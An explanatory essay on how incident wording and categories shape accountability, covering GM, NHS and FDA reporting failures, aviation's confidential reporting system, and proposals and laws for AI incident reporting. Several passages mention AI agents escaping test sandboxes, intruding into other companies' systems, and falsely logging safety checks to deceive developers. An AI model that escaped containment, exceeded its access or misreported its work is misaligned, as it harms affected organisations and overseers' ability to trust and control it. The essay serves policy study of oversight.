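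In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame went to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Much of this was proportional spreading, like the second juror's, but in 26 cases the user or the victim ended up with more than a proportional share. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so they can't say whether calling an AI "rogue" makes jurors blame it, but they do show that blame placed on an AI doesn't automatically return to the deployer.

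Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. If shares of blame must add up to 100%, any blame given to the AI reduces someone else's share, but people who rate each party separately can blame everyone. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story didn't significantly change how much participants blamed the AI. The jurors' task is closer to a lawsuit, since courts often have to divide a fixed sum. Public opinion works more like separate ratings, so a company's public image could suffer even if people also blame its model.

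None of these experiments compares the sentences that matter most in this dispute, such as "the agent escaped" and "we left the test environment connected to the internet". Even the plainer version of the Dr. A.I. story makes the chatbot the source of the bad advice, and neither version mentions a decision by the company.

### From readers to investigators

These experiments randomly assigned people to different wordings, so they can show that the wording caused a change in judgement. But participants read about one event, once, and couldn't order an investigation. Inside an organisation, somebody first decides what kind of event has occurred, and that decision determines who will read the report.

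The evidence about choosing a mild category comes from individual cases. These show real consequences, but several things usually went wrong at once. The cases also came to light because the outcome was terrible, and nobody has counted the organisations that chose a mild category and were right to do so.

### General Motors and "customer convenience"

In several small cars that General Motors (GM) sold in the 2000s, a light knock or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition switch out of its "run" position. The engine then cut out while the car was moving, which disabled the power steering and the airbags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, more than a decade after its engineers first found problems with the switch. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

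Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated the delay for GM and published his report in 2014. He found that engineers had classed the stalling as a "customer convenience" issue in 2004 and 2005. They reasoned that a driver could still steer and brake, and they didn't realise that the airbags would fail.

Because GM classed the problem as a matter of convenience, a fix had to compete for money. A safety defect would have gone into the process that leads to a recall, where the cost of a repair is no excuse for leaving it undone. Engineers considered several fixes in 2005 and closed the matter because none offered an acceptable business case. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin advising customers to take heavy items off their key rings. Its author left out the word "stall", which people at GM regarded as a "hot" word because it might suggest that the cars needed a recall.

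In a 2008 training presentation, General Motors (GM) told employees not to write 69 words and phrases, including "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". It suggested "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attached the presentation to its consent order with GM in May 2014.

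Some of that advice was sensible. Calling a car a "rolling sarcophagus" doesn't help an investigator understand the switch, and a plaintiff's lawyer could read the phrase to a jury. But the list also included "defect" and "safety". Under American law, a manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. An engineer who avoids both words can describe the fault fully without prompting anyone to ask whether the deadline has started. In the consent order, GM admitted it had missed that deadline and paid $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty.

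The engineers chose the "customer convenience" category at least two years before the training presentation, so the popular story that the list of words led to that choice is wrong. The list is more useful as evidence of GM's attitude to written records.

The delay had other causes besides the category. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a better switch without changing the part number, which misled colleagues who later tried to work out why older cars were crashing. In 2007 NHTSA reviewed airbag failures in these cars and decided not to open an investigation. A safety label in 2005 would probably have brought a recall sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

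### Shrewsbury and Telford

Donna Ockenden, a senior midwife, led an independent review of maternity care at the Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust in England. Her final 2022 report covered 1,486 families, most of whom had received care between 2000 and 2019. She concluded that 201 babies might have survived with better care.

At the time, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital that declared a "serious incident" had to record it on a national system and tell the body that paid for its services, which could check the quality of the investigation. The trust instead put some of its most serious maternity cases through a "High Risk Case Review", which it ran itself. Ockenden found that the trust had wrongly downgraded these cases, apparently to avoid outside scrutiny, and that this had hidden the number of serious incidents for years.

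"High Risk Case Review" sounds at least as alarming as "serious incident", so a critic looking for soft language would have found nothing wrong with it. A parent who heard it would assume that the hospital was taking the case seriously. The name mattered only because the national rules didn't apply to reviews with that name.

The health secretary ordered the review only in 2017, after two couples whose daughters had died in 2009 and 2016 collected other cases and pressed the government to act. The review began with 23 cases. Parents had to do what the reporting system was meant to do, and they knew only about the cases they could find.

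Correctly classifying an event as a serious incident would at least have left a record that someone outside the trust could count. It would not have guaranteed a good investigation. Ockenden also criticised the quality of the trust's formal inquiries, and found that outside bodies had at times been too easily reassured.

### Deaths filed under other headings

Makers of medical devices report problems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a form that asks them to choose a type of event, such as death, injury or malfunction, and to describe what happened in free text. FDA staff review every report that the sender marks as a death, but not every report in the other categories.

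In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Christina Lalani and colleagues compared the two parts of the form. They used software to search the descriptions for phrases indicating that a patient had died, then checked a sample by hand. They estimated that senders had put about 23% of the reports involving a death in a category other than death. That came to roughly 31,500 reports between the end of 1991 and April 2020.

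Some senders may have believed that the device had nothing to do with the death. But manufacturers must report a death if their device may have contributed to it, so doubt about the device's role is not a good reason to choose "malfunction". The study can't show how many of the errors were deliberate.

This example does separate tone from category unusually well. Lalani and colleagues could find the deaths only because the senders had mentioned them in the descriptions. An FDA reviewer who opened one of these reports would have learned that the patient had died, but the wrong category made a reviewer less likely to open it.

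A regulator can create the same problem. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send certain reports as summaries to a database that the public couldn't search. In 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News found that the public database held 84 reports of harm from surgical staplers for 2016, while manufacturers had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the other one. A surgeon who checked the public record would have thought staplers much safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports.

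Rules on AI incidents also use thresholds, so a company that describes an event candidly may still put it in a category whose reports nobody outside the company has to read.

### Neutral wording with consequences

If soft wording always weakened accountability, dry reports should rarely name a powerful organisation or cost it anything. There are clear exceptions.

In March 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which doesn't assign legal fault, investigated the crash. Its report is technical in tone. It describes how the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It also records that Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving,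 and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

The board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Readers can see from the report that the software did not act alone. Prosecutors had decided before the report came out that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An investigator can describe a company's decisions in neutral language, but someone else has to impose any penalty.

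American car recall notices avoid blame but still hold the manufacturer accountable. Federal regulations require the manufacturer to tell owners that it "has decided that a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". This wording contains no accusation of negligence, and the company doesn't have to apologise. But the notice must name the company and may not deny the defect, and the company generally has to repair the car free of charge. GM had to send owners this statement in 2014, about nine years after its engineers had classified the faulty switch as a customer convenience issue.

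## Does aviation's protection for reporters suit AI companies?

Proposals for confidential reporting of AI incidents often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. ASRS relies very little on gentle wording, because a pilot can describe her own mistake bluntly when NASA removes her name and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives some penalties. But ASRS protects individuals, and most accounts of AI incidents come from companies. An engineer at an AI company could use much the same protection as a pilot. The argument for protecting her employer is weaker, because a company fears publicity and lawsuits more than fines, and outsiders often can't see what went wrong inside it.

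### How the American system works

Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake to ASRS. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a pilot's licence, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy Californian airport. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the message and he thought he had permission to enter.

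The rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the daily routine:

1. The reporter explains what happened, online or by post, and gives a name and contact details on an identification strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. In both cases the name stays on it.
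3. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask for details.
4. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
5. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. They enter selected reports in a public database and destroy the originals.

NASA's analysts know at first who the reporter is, so they can ask questions, which they couldn't do if reports were unsigned. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone, unless the reports concern crimes or accidents. The agency says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

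The receipt matters because the FAA may learn of the mistake in another way, such as from radar. It can then open a case and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. And she must have reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have. Even if she meets all four conditions, the finding that she broke a rule stands.

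### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA first tried to run the scheme itself. In December 1974 an airliner crashed in the mountains of Virginia, killing 92 people. NASA notes that an incident at United Airlines in October had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared it only within the company. The FAA started a reporting programme the following spring, which ran for about a year "without result", according to Eisenbraun (1980) in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

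Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near-collisions, and pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore brought in NASA as an "honest broker" and negotiated with the organisations, offering their members immunity and anonymity. It also agreed to remove airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database.

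That last concession meant a passenger or researcher could no longer use the data to find out which airline or aircraft had the most problems. An AI database built on the same terms would leave out the developer and the model. NASA has since relaxed the rule on aircraft and has, for example, searched its records for failures of a particular system on the Boeing 737.

### What happened when the protection changed

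The Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first three months under NASA, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Its name had barely changed from Aviation Safety Reporting Program, so a friendlier label can't explain the increase. But NASA took over at the same time as the agreement with the pilots' organisations, and nobody can separate their effects.

Originally, if one person filed a report in time, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish this "blanket immunity", which the agency thought was stopping it from enforcing its rules. The president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) called the idea "a return to ignorance". Bond compromised, and under the current rules only the person who files gets the waiver.

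Reports to NASA's scheme rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, and now usually exceed 10,000 a month, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. These figures reflect more than candour, because airlines can now forward copies of their internal reports automatically and the count depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. Still, the long growth suggests that a narrow immunity can be enough to keep people reporting.

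People also report for reasons other than immunity. AOPA says about 42% of reports don't involve breaking a rule. Those reporters had no penalty to avoid and presumably wanted someone to fix the problem.

### Denmark and the European Union

Denmark is the most striking example of reports rising after a change in the law. In 2000 the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on television why controllers kept quiet about their mistakes. Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that required controllers to report incidents and protected those who did so within 72 hours. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. Controllers who failed to report could be fined, as could anyone who broke a report's confidentiality.

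Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic service Naviair, said that controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in its first year. These totals exaggerate the change, because the new system also collected many minor events that controllers hadn't previously reported. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, the most comparable category, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

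Even a threefold increase is large, but immunity for reporters was not the only change. The law also made it an offence not to report, and Naviair's managers promoted the system and told controllers what they had learned from it. Denmark's experience is therefore good evidence that these measures work together, but much weaker evidence that immunity would work alone.

The European Union adopted a similar combination in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation workers must report certain events within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and governments may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches they learn of only from a report. National criminal law still applies, and the protection does not cover wilful misconduct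 or an obvious and serious disregard of risk. Each organisation must also write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives.

The regulation therefore treats companies and their staff differently. The airline must report safety problems, and the employee who disclosed them gets most of the protection. This lets regulators force companies to report while still reassuring the people who know what happened.

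### Laboratories, and how much wording matters

*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) compares aviation with laboratories, which lack aviation's rules protecting people who report incidents. It is based on interviews with 15 laboratory workers and five aviation workers, all recruited through the author's contacts. Only two of the laboratory workers said their managers encouraged reporting. Twelve worked in places that had a reporting system but used it only for serious events. After a vial of HIV samples burst and drops got into one worker's eyes, a colleague had to persuade the worker to tell the supervisor.

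By contrast, the aviation workers described a habit of reporting, and one regulator had received around 30,000 reports in a year. But they also recalled that in the early 1990s, controllers who had made a serious mistake joined what they called the "30-day club". These controllers said nothing for 30 days, until the tapes holding the radar and voice recordings had been reused. Crews now know that their aircraft transmits data throughout the flight, and one interviewee summed up their attitude as "we might as well report it."

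Another interviewee recalled a case in which prosecutors charged three control-tower staff whose employer had already decided not to blame them. A court convicted two of the three but imposed no sentence, and reporting "simply stopped." The interviewee dated the incident to around 1989, but the details closely match a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998. According to published accounts of that case, reports fell by about half. The prosecution changed what staff expected to happen to them, although the wording of the reporting form stayed the same.

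With only 20 interviewees, the study can't show how common these attitudes are, and laboratories differ from airlines in training, monitoring and law. Still, two of the interviewees' accounts suggest that blame-free wording earns trust slowly, and only when managers act accordingly. One laboratory worker said that even when managers promise not to blame anyone, staff can't be sure that nothing will happen. Another, a supervisor who encouraged reports, said the team took two or three years to trust that encouragement.

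None of the changes in aviation was mainly about language, so wording can explain little of the increase in reports. Protection may even make soft wording unnecessary. When NASA took over, one argument for immunity was that it would allow "absolute candor" and let reporters describe what others had done without getting them punished. Accascina could write that he had misheard the controller and entered the airspace. If he had feared for his licence, it would have been safer to write "an airspace deviation occurred", but the report would have been less useful.

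### Why a company is not a pilot

Pilots report to NASA because doing so can spare them a penalty from the FAA, which regularly suspends the licences they need to work. Regulators rarely fine AI companies over near misses, so a promise to waive penalties would give these companies little reason to report. They worry more about their reputations and private lawsuits, which a regulator's waiver doesn't cover.

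The value of immunity also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 20% chance that the FAA will notice her mistake, and a suspension would cost her $10,000. Immunity is worth $2,000 to her, and filing takes perhaps an hour. Now suppose an AI company has had a near miss that only its own staff saw. It puts the chance of discovery at 2% and the fine at $1 million, so immunity is worth $20,000. If a confidential report has a 1% chance of leaking and costing $10 million in lost business, reporting costs the company $100,000 on average, so it will stay silent. If outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering the incident, immunity would be worth $300,000 and the company would report. These figures are invented, but they show why a safe harbour works poorly unless outsiders have a good chance of discovering incidents themselves.

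Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, objected that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, whereas the public knew nothing about AI incidents until the companies chose to speak. This is slightly too strong, since by his own account Hugging Face detected the OpenAI intrusion itself, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. A company whose systems an agent breaks into has a fair chance of noticing. But when a researcher stops an agent that nearly escapes from a test, only the developer knows, and aviation relies most on voluntary reports for near misses like these.

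Company logs could serve the same purpose as radar recordings in aviation, provided the company keeps them. The 30-day club shows how people behave when they know the evidence will be deleted after a set time. Requiring developers to keep records of their agents' actions for a minimum period might therefore encourage more reporting than promising leniency would.

Keeping reports anonymous would also be harder. A pilot who reports to ASRS is one of hundreds of thousands, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five laboratories developing the most advanced models. A report that "a developer's agent broke into a code-sharing platform during a security test" could describe only a few companies, and journalists could probably identify the right one quickly. To disguise the company, an editor might have to remove the technical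 details that made the report useful.

These objections apply much less to the staff of AI companies. An engineer who connected a sandbox to the internet by mistake has a job to lose, as a pilot does, and a neutral body could take her report without telling her employer. Unlike whistleblowers, who usually accuse someone else, she could also report her own mistake. She would need protection from the company more than from the state, so the European rule against penalising staff is a better model than the FAA's waiver. Her colleagues might still recognise the incident, so she would need a ban on retaliation as well as a promise of confidentiality.

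### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most developed proposal to copy aviation is for companies. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, invited comments on a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (*Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). People from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, wrote the draft. It promises analysis focused on "learning rather than blame" and cites ASRS as an example.

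Members would have to report when an AI system gets into another organisation's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report some near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would notify the affected organisation as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days "when appropriate", and describe its repairs within 90 days. It would also keep records of the agent's prompts, actions and permissions.

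The draft's rule on intent is well worded. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the draft, and a company must still report an incident if its agent believed the target was a simulation. A member therefore couldn't avoid a report by arguing that the agent meant no harm. The public account after 30 days also goes further than ASRS, which never publishes a named report. But that account is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a cautious legal department could find such a constraint in most incidents.

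SAFE's supporters describe the aviation model rather loosely. The Linux Foundation writes that ASRS analyses and responds to "flight accidents", but NASA passes reports of accidents to other agencies with names attached. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that incidents in NASA's system can be investigated with data from flight recorders. ASRS relies mainly on reporters' written accounts and what they add by phone. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which an independent authority carries out. SAFE would cover actual intrusions as well as near misses, so a better comparison for its most serious cases is an accident investigation, where the company under scrutiny doesn't write the report.

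The larger difference is that SAFE offers no legal protection. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour and that its founders are counting on security specialists' habit of sharing information. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence, because the companies with the most to disclose weren't members. Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

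The AI company TinyFish also warns that a plaintiff could demand the records a member had preserved for SAFE, because the draft says that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". A member's lawyers might then want to keep as few records as possible and word the report vaguely. The warning is fair, although a court can already order a company to hand over relevant records it has kept for any other reason.

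### A neutral recipient

Accascina supports SAFE but thinks it lacks an equivalent of NASA. He trusted ASRS because his report went to NASA, a public body that could neither punish him nor profit from what he said. SAFE would be built around its participating organisations, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation answers that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. That would stop one company from dominating, but the many companies running the exchange may still have interests that the public doesn't share.

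One such interest concerns publication. The draft would allow SAFE to publish findings when it is safe to do so, and Accascina asks for whom it must be safe. A company could easily treat damage to its reputation as a safety risk. He proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing their lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that expire and that someone else can review. ASRS works this way, and anyone can search its database and read its newsletter.

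He also warns that whoever builds the system will decide what counts as an incident. He compares it with the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, which began under American private-sector leadership in 1998 and did not fully leave US government oversight until 2016. He proposes involving international bodies such as the OECD before SAFE settles its categories. Those categories will determine what anyone can later count, so the proposal seems more urgent than its wording suggests. But international bodies are slow. And when Flores asked what SAFE could offer a company that does not want to report, Accascina could answer only that a common record was better than none.

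### What a safe harbour would cost

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations, including a trial of safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting". The others would make companies report near misses and incidents during internal testing, require independent investigations of serious cases, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, specify what data developers must keep, and introduce checks that developers fix what went wrong. Kara starts from the Hugging Face intrusion, which fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

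The combination answers much of Flores's objection. If the law requires a report and someone outside can check the logs, a company risks more by staying silent and has more reason to be candid in return for leniency. A safe harbour introduced without the other six would seem to give companies leniency for less in return.

The term covers several different promises, and people who favour one may oppose another:

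- Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want safe harbours for outside researchers who test AI models. This protects the critics of a company, and the company gives up very little.
- IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith, which would reward reporting without reducing anyone's right to sue.
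- The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to remain liable for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor".

Limits like aviation's could reconcile the interests of the public and victims. ASRS doesn't waive penalties for accidents or crimes, so its protection stops roughly where somebody else has been seriously harmed. A safe harbour with the same limits would cover an incident in which a researcher stopped an agent before it left its sandbox, but probably not an intrusion into another company's systems. The public would give up fines for incidents that hurt nobody, and victims would keep their claims.

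Other conditions are harder to apply to AI companies. The FAA refuses the waiver to a pilot it has found in violation within the past five years. A pilot can reasonably expect to meet that condition, but a company running millions of agent tasks might lose its protection in the first month. If lawmakers dropped the condition, the company could report the same failure repeatedly without penalty.

Aviation does have arrangements for companies, one modest and one risky. The modest one is an order that the FAA finalised on 28 October 2026. It covers safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records that organisations share voluntarily through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the public generally won't be able to obtain this material through freedom-of-information requests. The order excludes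 information about possible crimes, intentional falsification and reckless conduct, and the FAA can still publish findings without names. It offers secrecy but not immunity from penalties, which may be closer to what an AI company needs. However, journalists and researchers lose access to the originals, possibly for good.

The FAA has also long waived fines for airlines that promptly disclose their own inadvertent violations and fix them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to report that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for several days, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The airline's report had been candid enough, but nobody made the waiver depend on grounding the aircraft, and the supervisor had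 grown too close to the company. GovAI's proposal to follow up on repairs would therefore matter at least as much as the promise of leniency.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies need a stronger reason to report than they have now. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may partly explain this, and it favours both a broader reading of the law and stronger incentives for voluntary reports. If uncertainty was the main reason, clearer rules would sacrifice less accountability than immunity would.

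### Reporting without admitting fault

American regulations on medical devices give manufacturers a smaller protection that bears directly on wording. A manufacturer's report to the FDA is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its staff caused or contributed to the event, and the manufacturer may file the report and still deny that it was to blame. Like the definition of "cause" in international aviation rules, this lets a writer state a fact without conceding liability.

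A similar clause for AI incidents would remove one excuse for vague language. A developer could write "we lowered the model's safeguards for this test" on an official form without the form counting as an admission of negligence. Victims would lose almost nothing, because they could still sue and use the underlying facts. But the clause would reassure a company's lawyers only a little, since an email showing that engineers knew of the weakness would be as damaging as before.

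Congress went further for hospitals and doctors, whose reports on medical devices generally can't be used as evidence in private lawsuits unless the person reporting knew the information was false. Manufacturers don't have that protection. The same distinction makes sense for AI, where a deployer that reports a fault in somebody else's model is like the hospital, and the developer is like the manufacturer.

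A no-admission clause doesn't guarantee an accurate report. The FDA's no-admission rule was in force for most of the years in which thousands of deaths involving devices were filed under categories other than death.

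## How AI incident databases and laws name failures

AI failures have no reporting form comparable to the one that medical device makers must send to the FDA. Most of the public record comes from databases that researchers, volunteers and one international organisation compile from news stories. These databases accept almost any alleged harm, and two of the three main ones have fields for the companies involved. Laws requiring companies to report failures cover far fewer events. A US federal definition from October 2026 covers many more events than those laws, but it treats the AI system as the source of the incident.

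### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modeled on aviation's accident records. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The words "alleged" and "implicated" let its editors record an event before anyone has established the cause. The editors also name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties harmed or nearly harmed. The website then puts these names into a standard sentence in which one party allegedly developed an AI system, another deployed it, and it harmed a third.

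The developer and deployer fields in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can identify a company that an incident's description leaves out. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes an AIID entry on a fatal crash in Indiana that begins "A Tesla on Autopilot mode failed to see a parked fire truck". This description makes the car the actor, but the fields list Tesla as both developer and deployer, so anyone who searches for the company will find the crash. Neither the description nor the fields mention any decision that Tesla made.

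AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". A controversy doesn't have to involve any of these. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the two databases as of May 2024, when AIAAIC had 905 entries and AIID had 657. Only six fields matched, including those for the developer and the deployer. AIAAIC also recorded the country, the sector and the system's purpose. It had no equivalent of AIID's field for the harmed parties, and only premium members could see its data on harm.

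Agarwal and Nene list six AIAAIC headlines from 2024. Headlines about how people built or used a system name whoever did so, as in "Adobe trained Firefly AI model on competitor images". Those about what a system produced make the product the actor. For example, "Leonardo AI generates celebrity non-consensual porn images" doesn't mention a user, though somebody must have asked for those images. Six headlines are too few to establish a pattern across the database, but headline writers could easily fall into this habit.

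The third database is the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused harm or infringed human rights. If harm is only plausible, the event is a "hazard". The monitor collects news articles, and software generates the summaries, the labels and the reasons for the labels.

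### A decision that had harmed nobody

OpenAI's decision to disband its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, shows how the three definitions differ. It probably isn't an incident under AIID's definition, since closing a team is neither a harm nor a near harm. AIAAIC could record it as a controversy. The OECD monitor's entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, labels it a hazard. The software-generated explanation is that nobody had reported actual harm, but removing dedicated oversight "plausibly increases the chance of future AI incidents".

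Publishing the reason along with the label lets readers dispute that reason rather than guess at it. For example, a critic might say that OpenAI gave the team's duties to other groups, so the risk may not have changed.

In the summary, OpenAI is the actor that "dissolved its Preparedness team", but the earlier intrusion is described as "rogue AI agents hacked Hugging Face". The software may have copied "rogue" from the article it was summarising. If so, one journalist's word choice is now in an international database, although the OECD says the monitor's content doesn't represent its official views.

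The OECD entry has fields for the industry, the type of harm, the affected stakeholders and the system's task, but none for the developer or deployer. Anyone counting OpenAI's hazards would have to search the text for the company's name. The harm field lists reputational and economic harm, even though the hazard label applies only when no harm has occurred. The field presumably refers to harm that might follow, so a researcher who counted harms from it alone would get the wrong total.

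People also introduce biases. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of AIID's incidents, so a few volunteers have a large influence on which failures enter the record. They also found that most of the leading news sources were American or British.

### Who responds to recorded harms

Naming a company is useful partly because people then know whom to ask for an explanation. Richards and colleagues tested how often an explanation follows, using all 962 incidents that AIID held in March 2025 and 4,743 related news reports. Editors knew both the developer and the deployer in 71.5% of the incidents. In almost 45% they were the same organisation.

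Since 2023, AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain a response. Under the database's definition, a response must be official and public, come from the system's alleged developer or deployer, and at least acknowledge the incident directly. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports that editors had tagged, covering 48 incidents, and found that only five met the definition.

One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Another came from a company whose security robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies that responded promised to learn from the incidents, but gave little detail about what they had learned or would do differently.

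Many of the other tagged reports quoted companies answering a journalist or regulator, and the companies often blamed somebody else. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and assured it that people wrote them. The developer of a sepsis-prediction algorithm that had performed worse in hospitals than advertised pointed out that customers could adjust it. Both statements might be true, but they are also examples of what Kate Crawford complained about, because each party in the chain can blame the next.

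Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. Their evidence is that incidents with a single developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents where both were unknown made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a tagged response.

The first difference could plausibly be due to chance, since a third of 48 incidents is 16 and about 22 would be expected. The second is too large for chance, but it doesn't measure companies' willingness to answer, because most incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and the "responses" came from victims, parents and legislators. When fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, editors tagged 21 reports as responses, on subjects such as parents' meetings, a police investigation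 and proposed laws. The tags show that people demand new rules when they have nobody to hold responsible, not that anonymity makes companies more accountable.

The finding that only five reports met the definition is more secure, though it also depends on what reached the database. AIID relies on submissions, mostly of news stories in English, so it could miss a thorough account that a company published but nobody submitted. An outside database can record a company's name, but forcing the company to explain itself takes legal power.

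### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

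Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't give these developers a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's list of serious incidents doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the Commission has said the term includes them, but that its guidance isn't binding.

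California's law, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident". According to the text in State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), any of four events qualifies:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
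3. A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

These thresholds produce odd results. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report the incident if one person broke a wrist as a result, but not if the model caused $900 million in damage and hurt nobody, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth part describes.

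The fourth part is the only one that requires no harm, and it makes a company's choice of words legally important. Suppose an agent writes in its log that it has run a safety check when it hasn't. The developer may have an incident to report if it calls this deception, but not if it calls it a logging error. Journalists can follow the Associated Press's advice to avoid words that imply a machine has a mind, but a compliance officer in California has to decide whether a model deceived someone.

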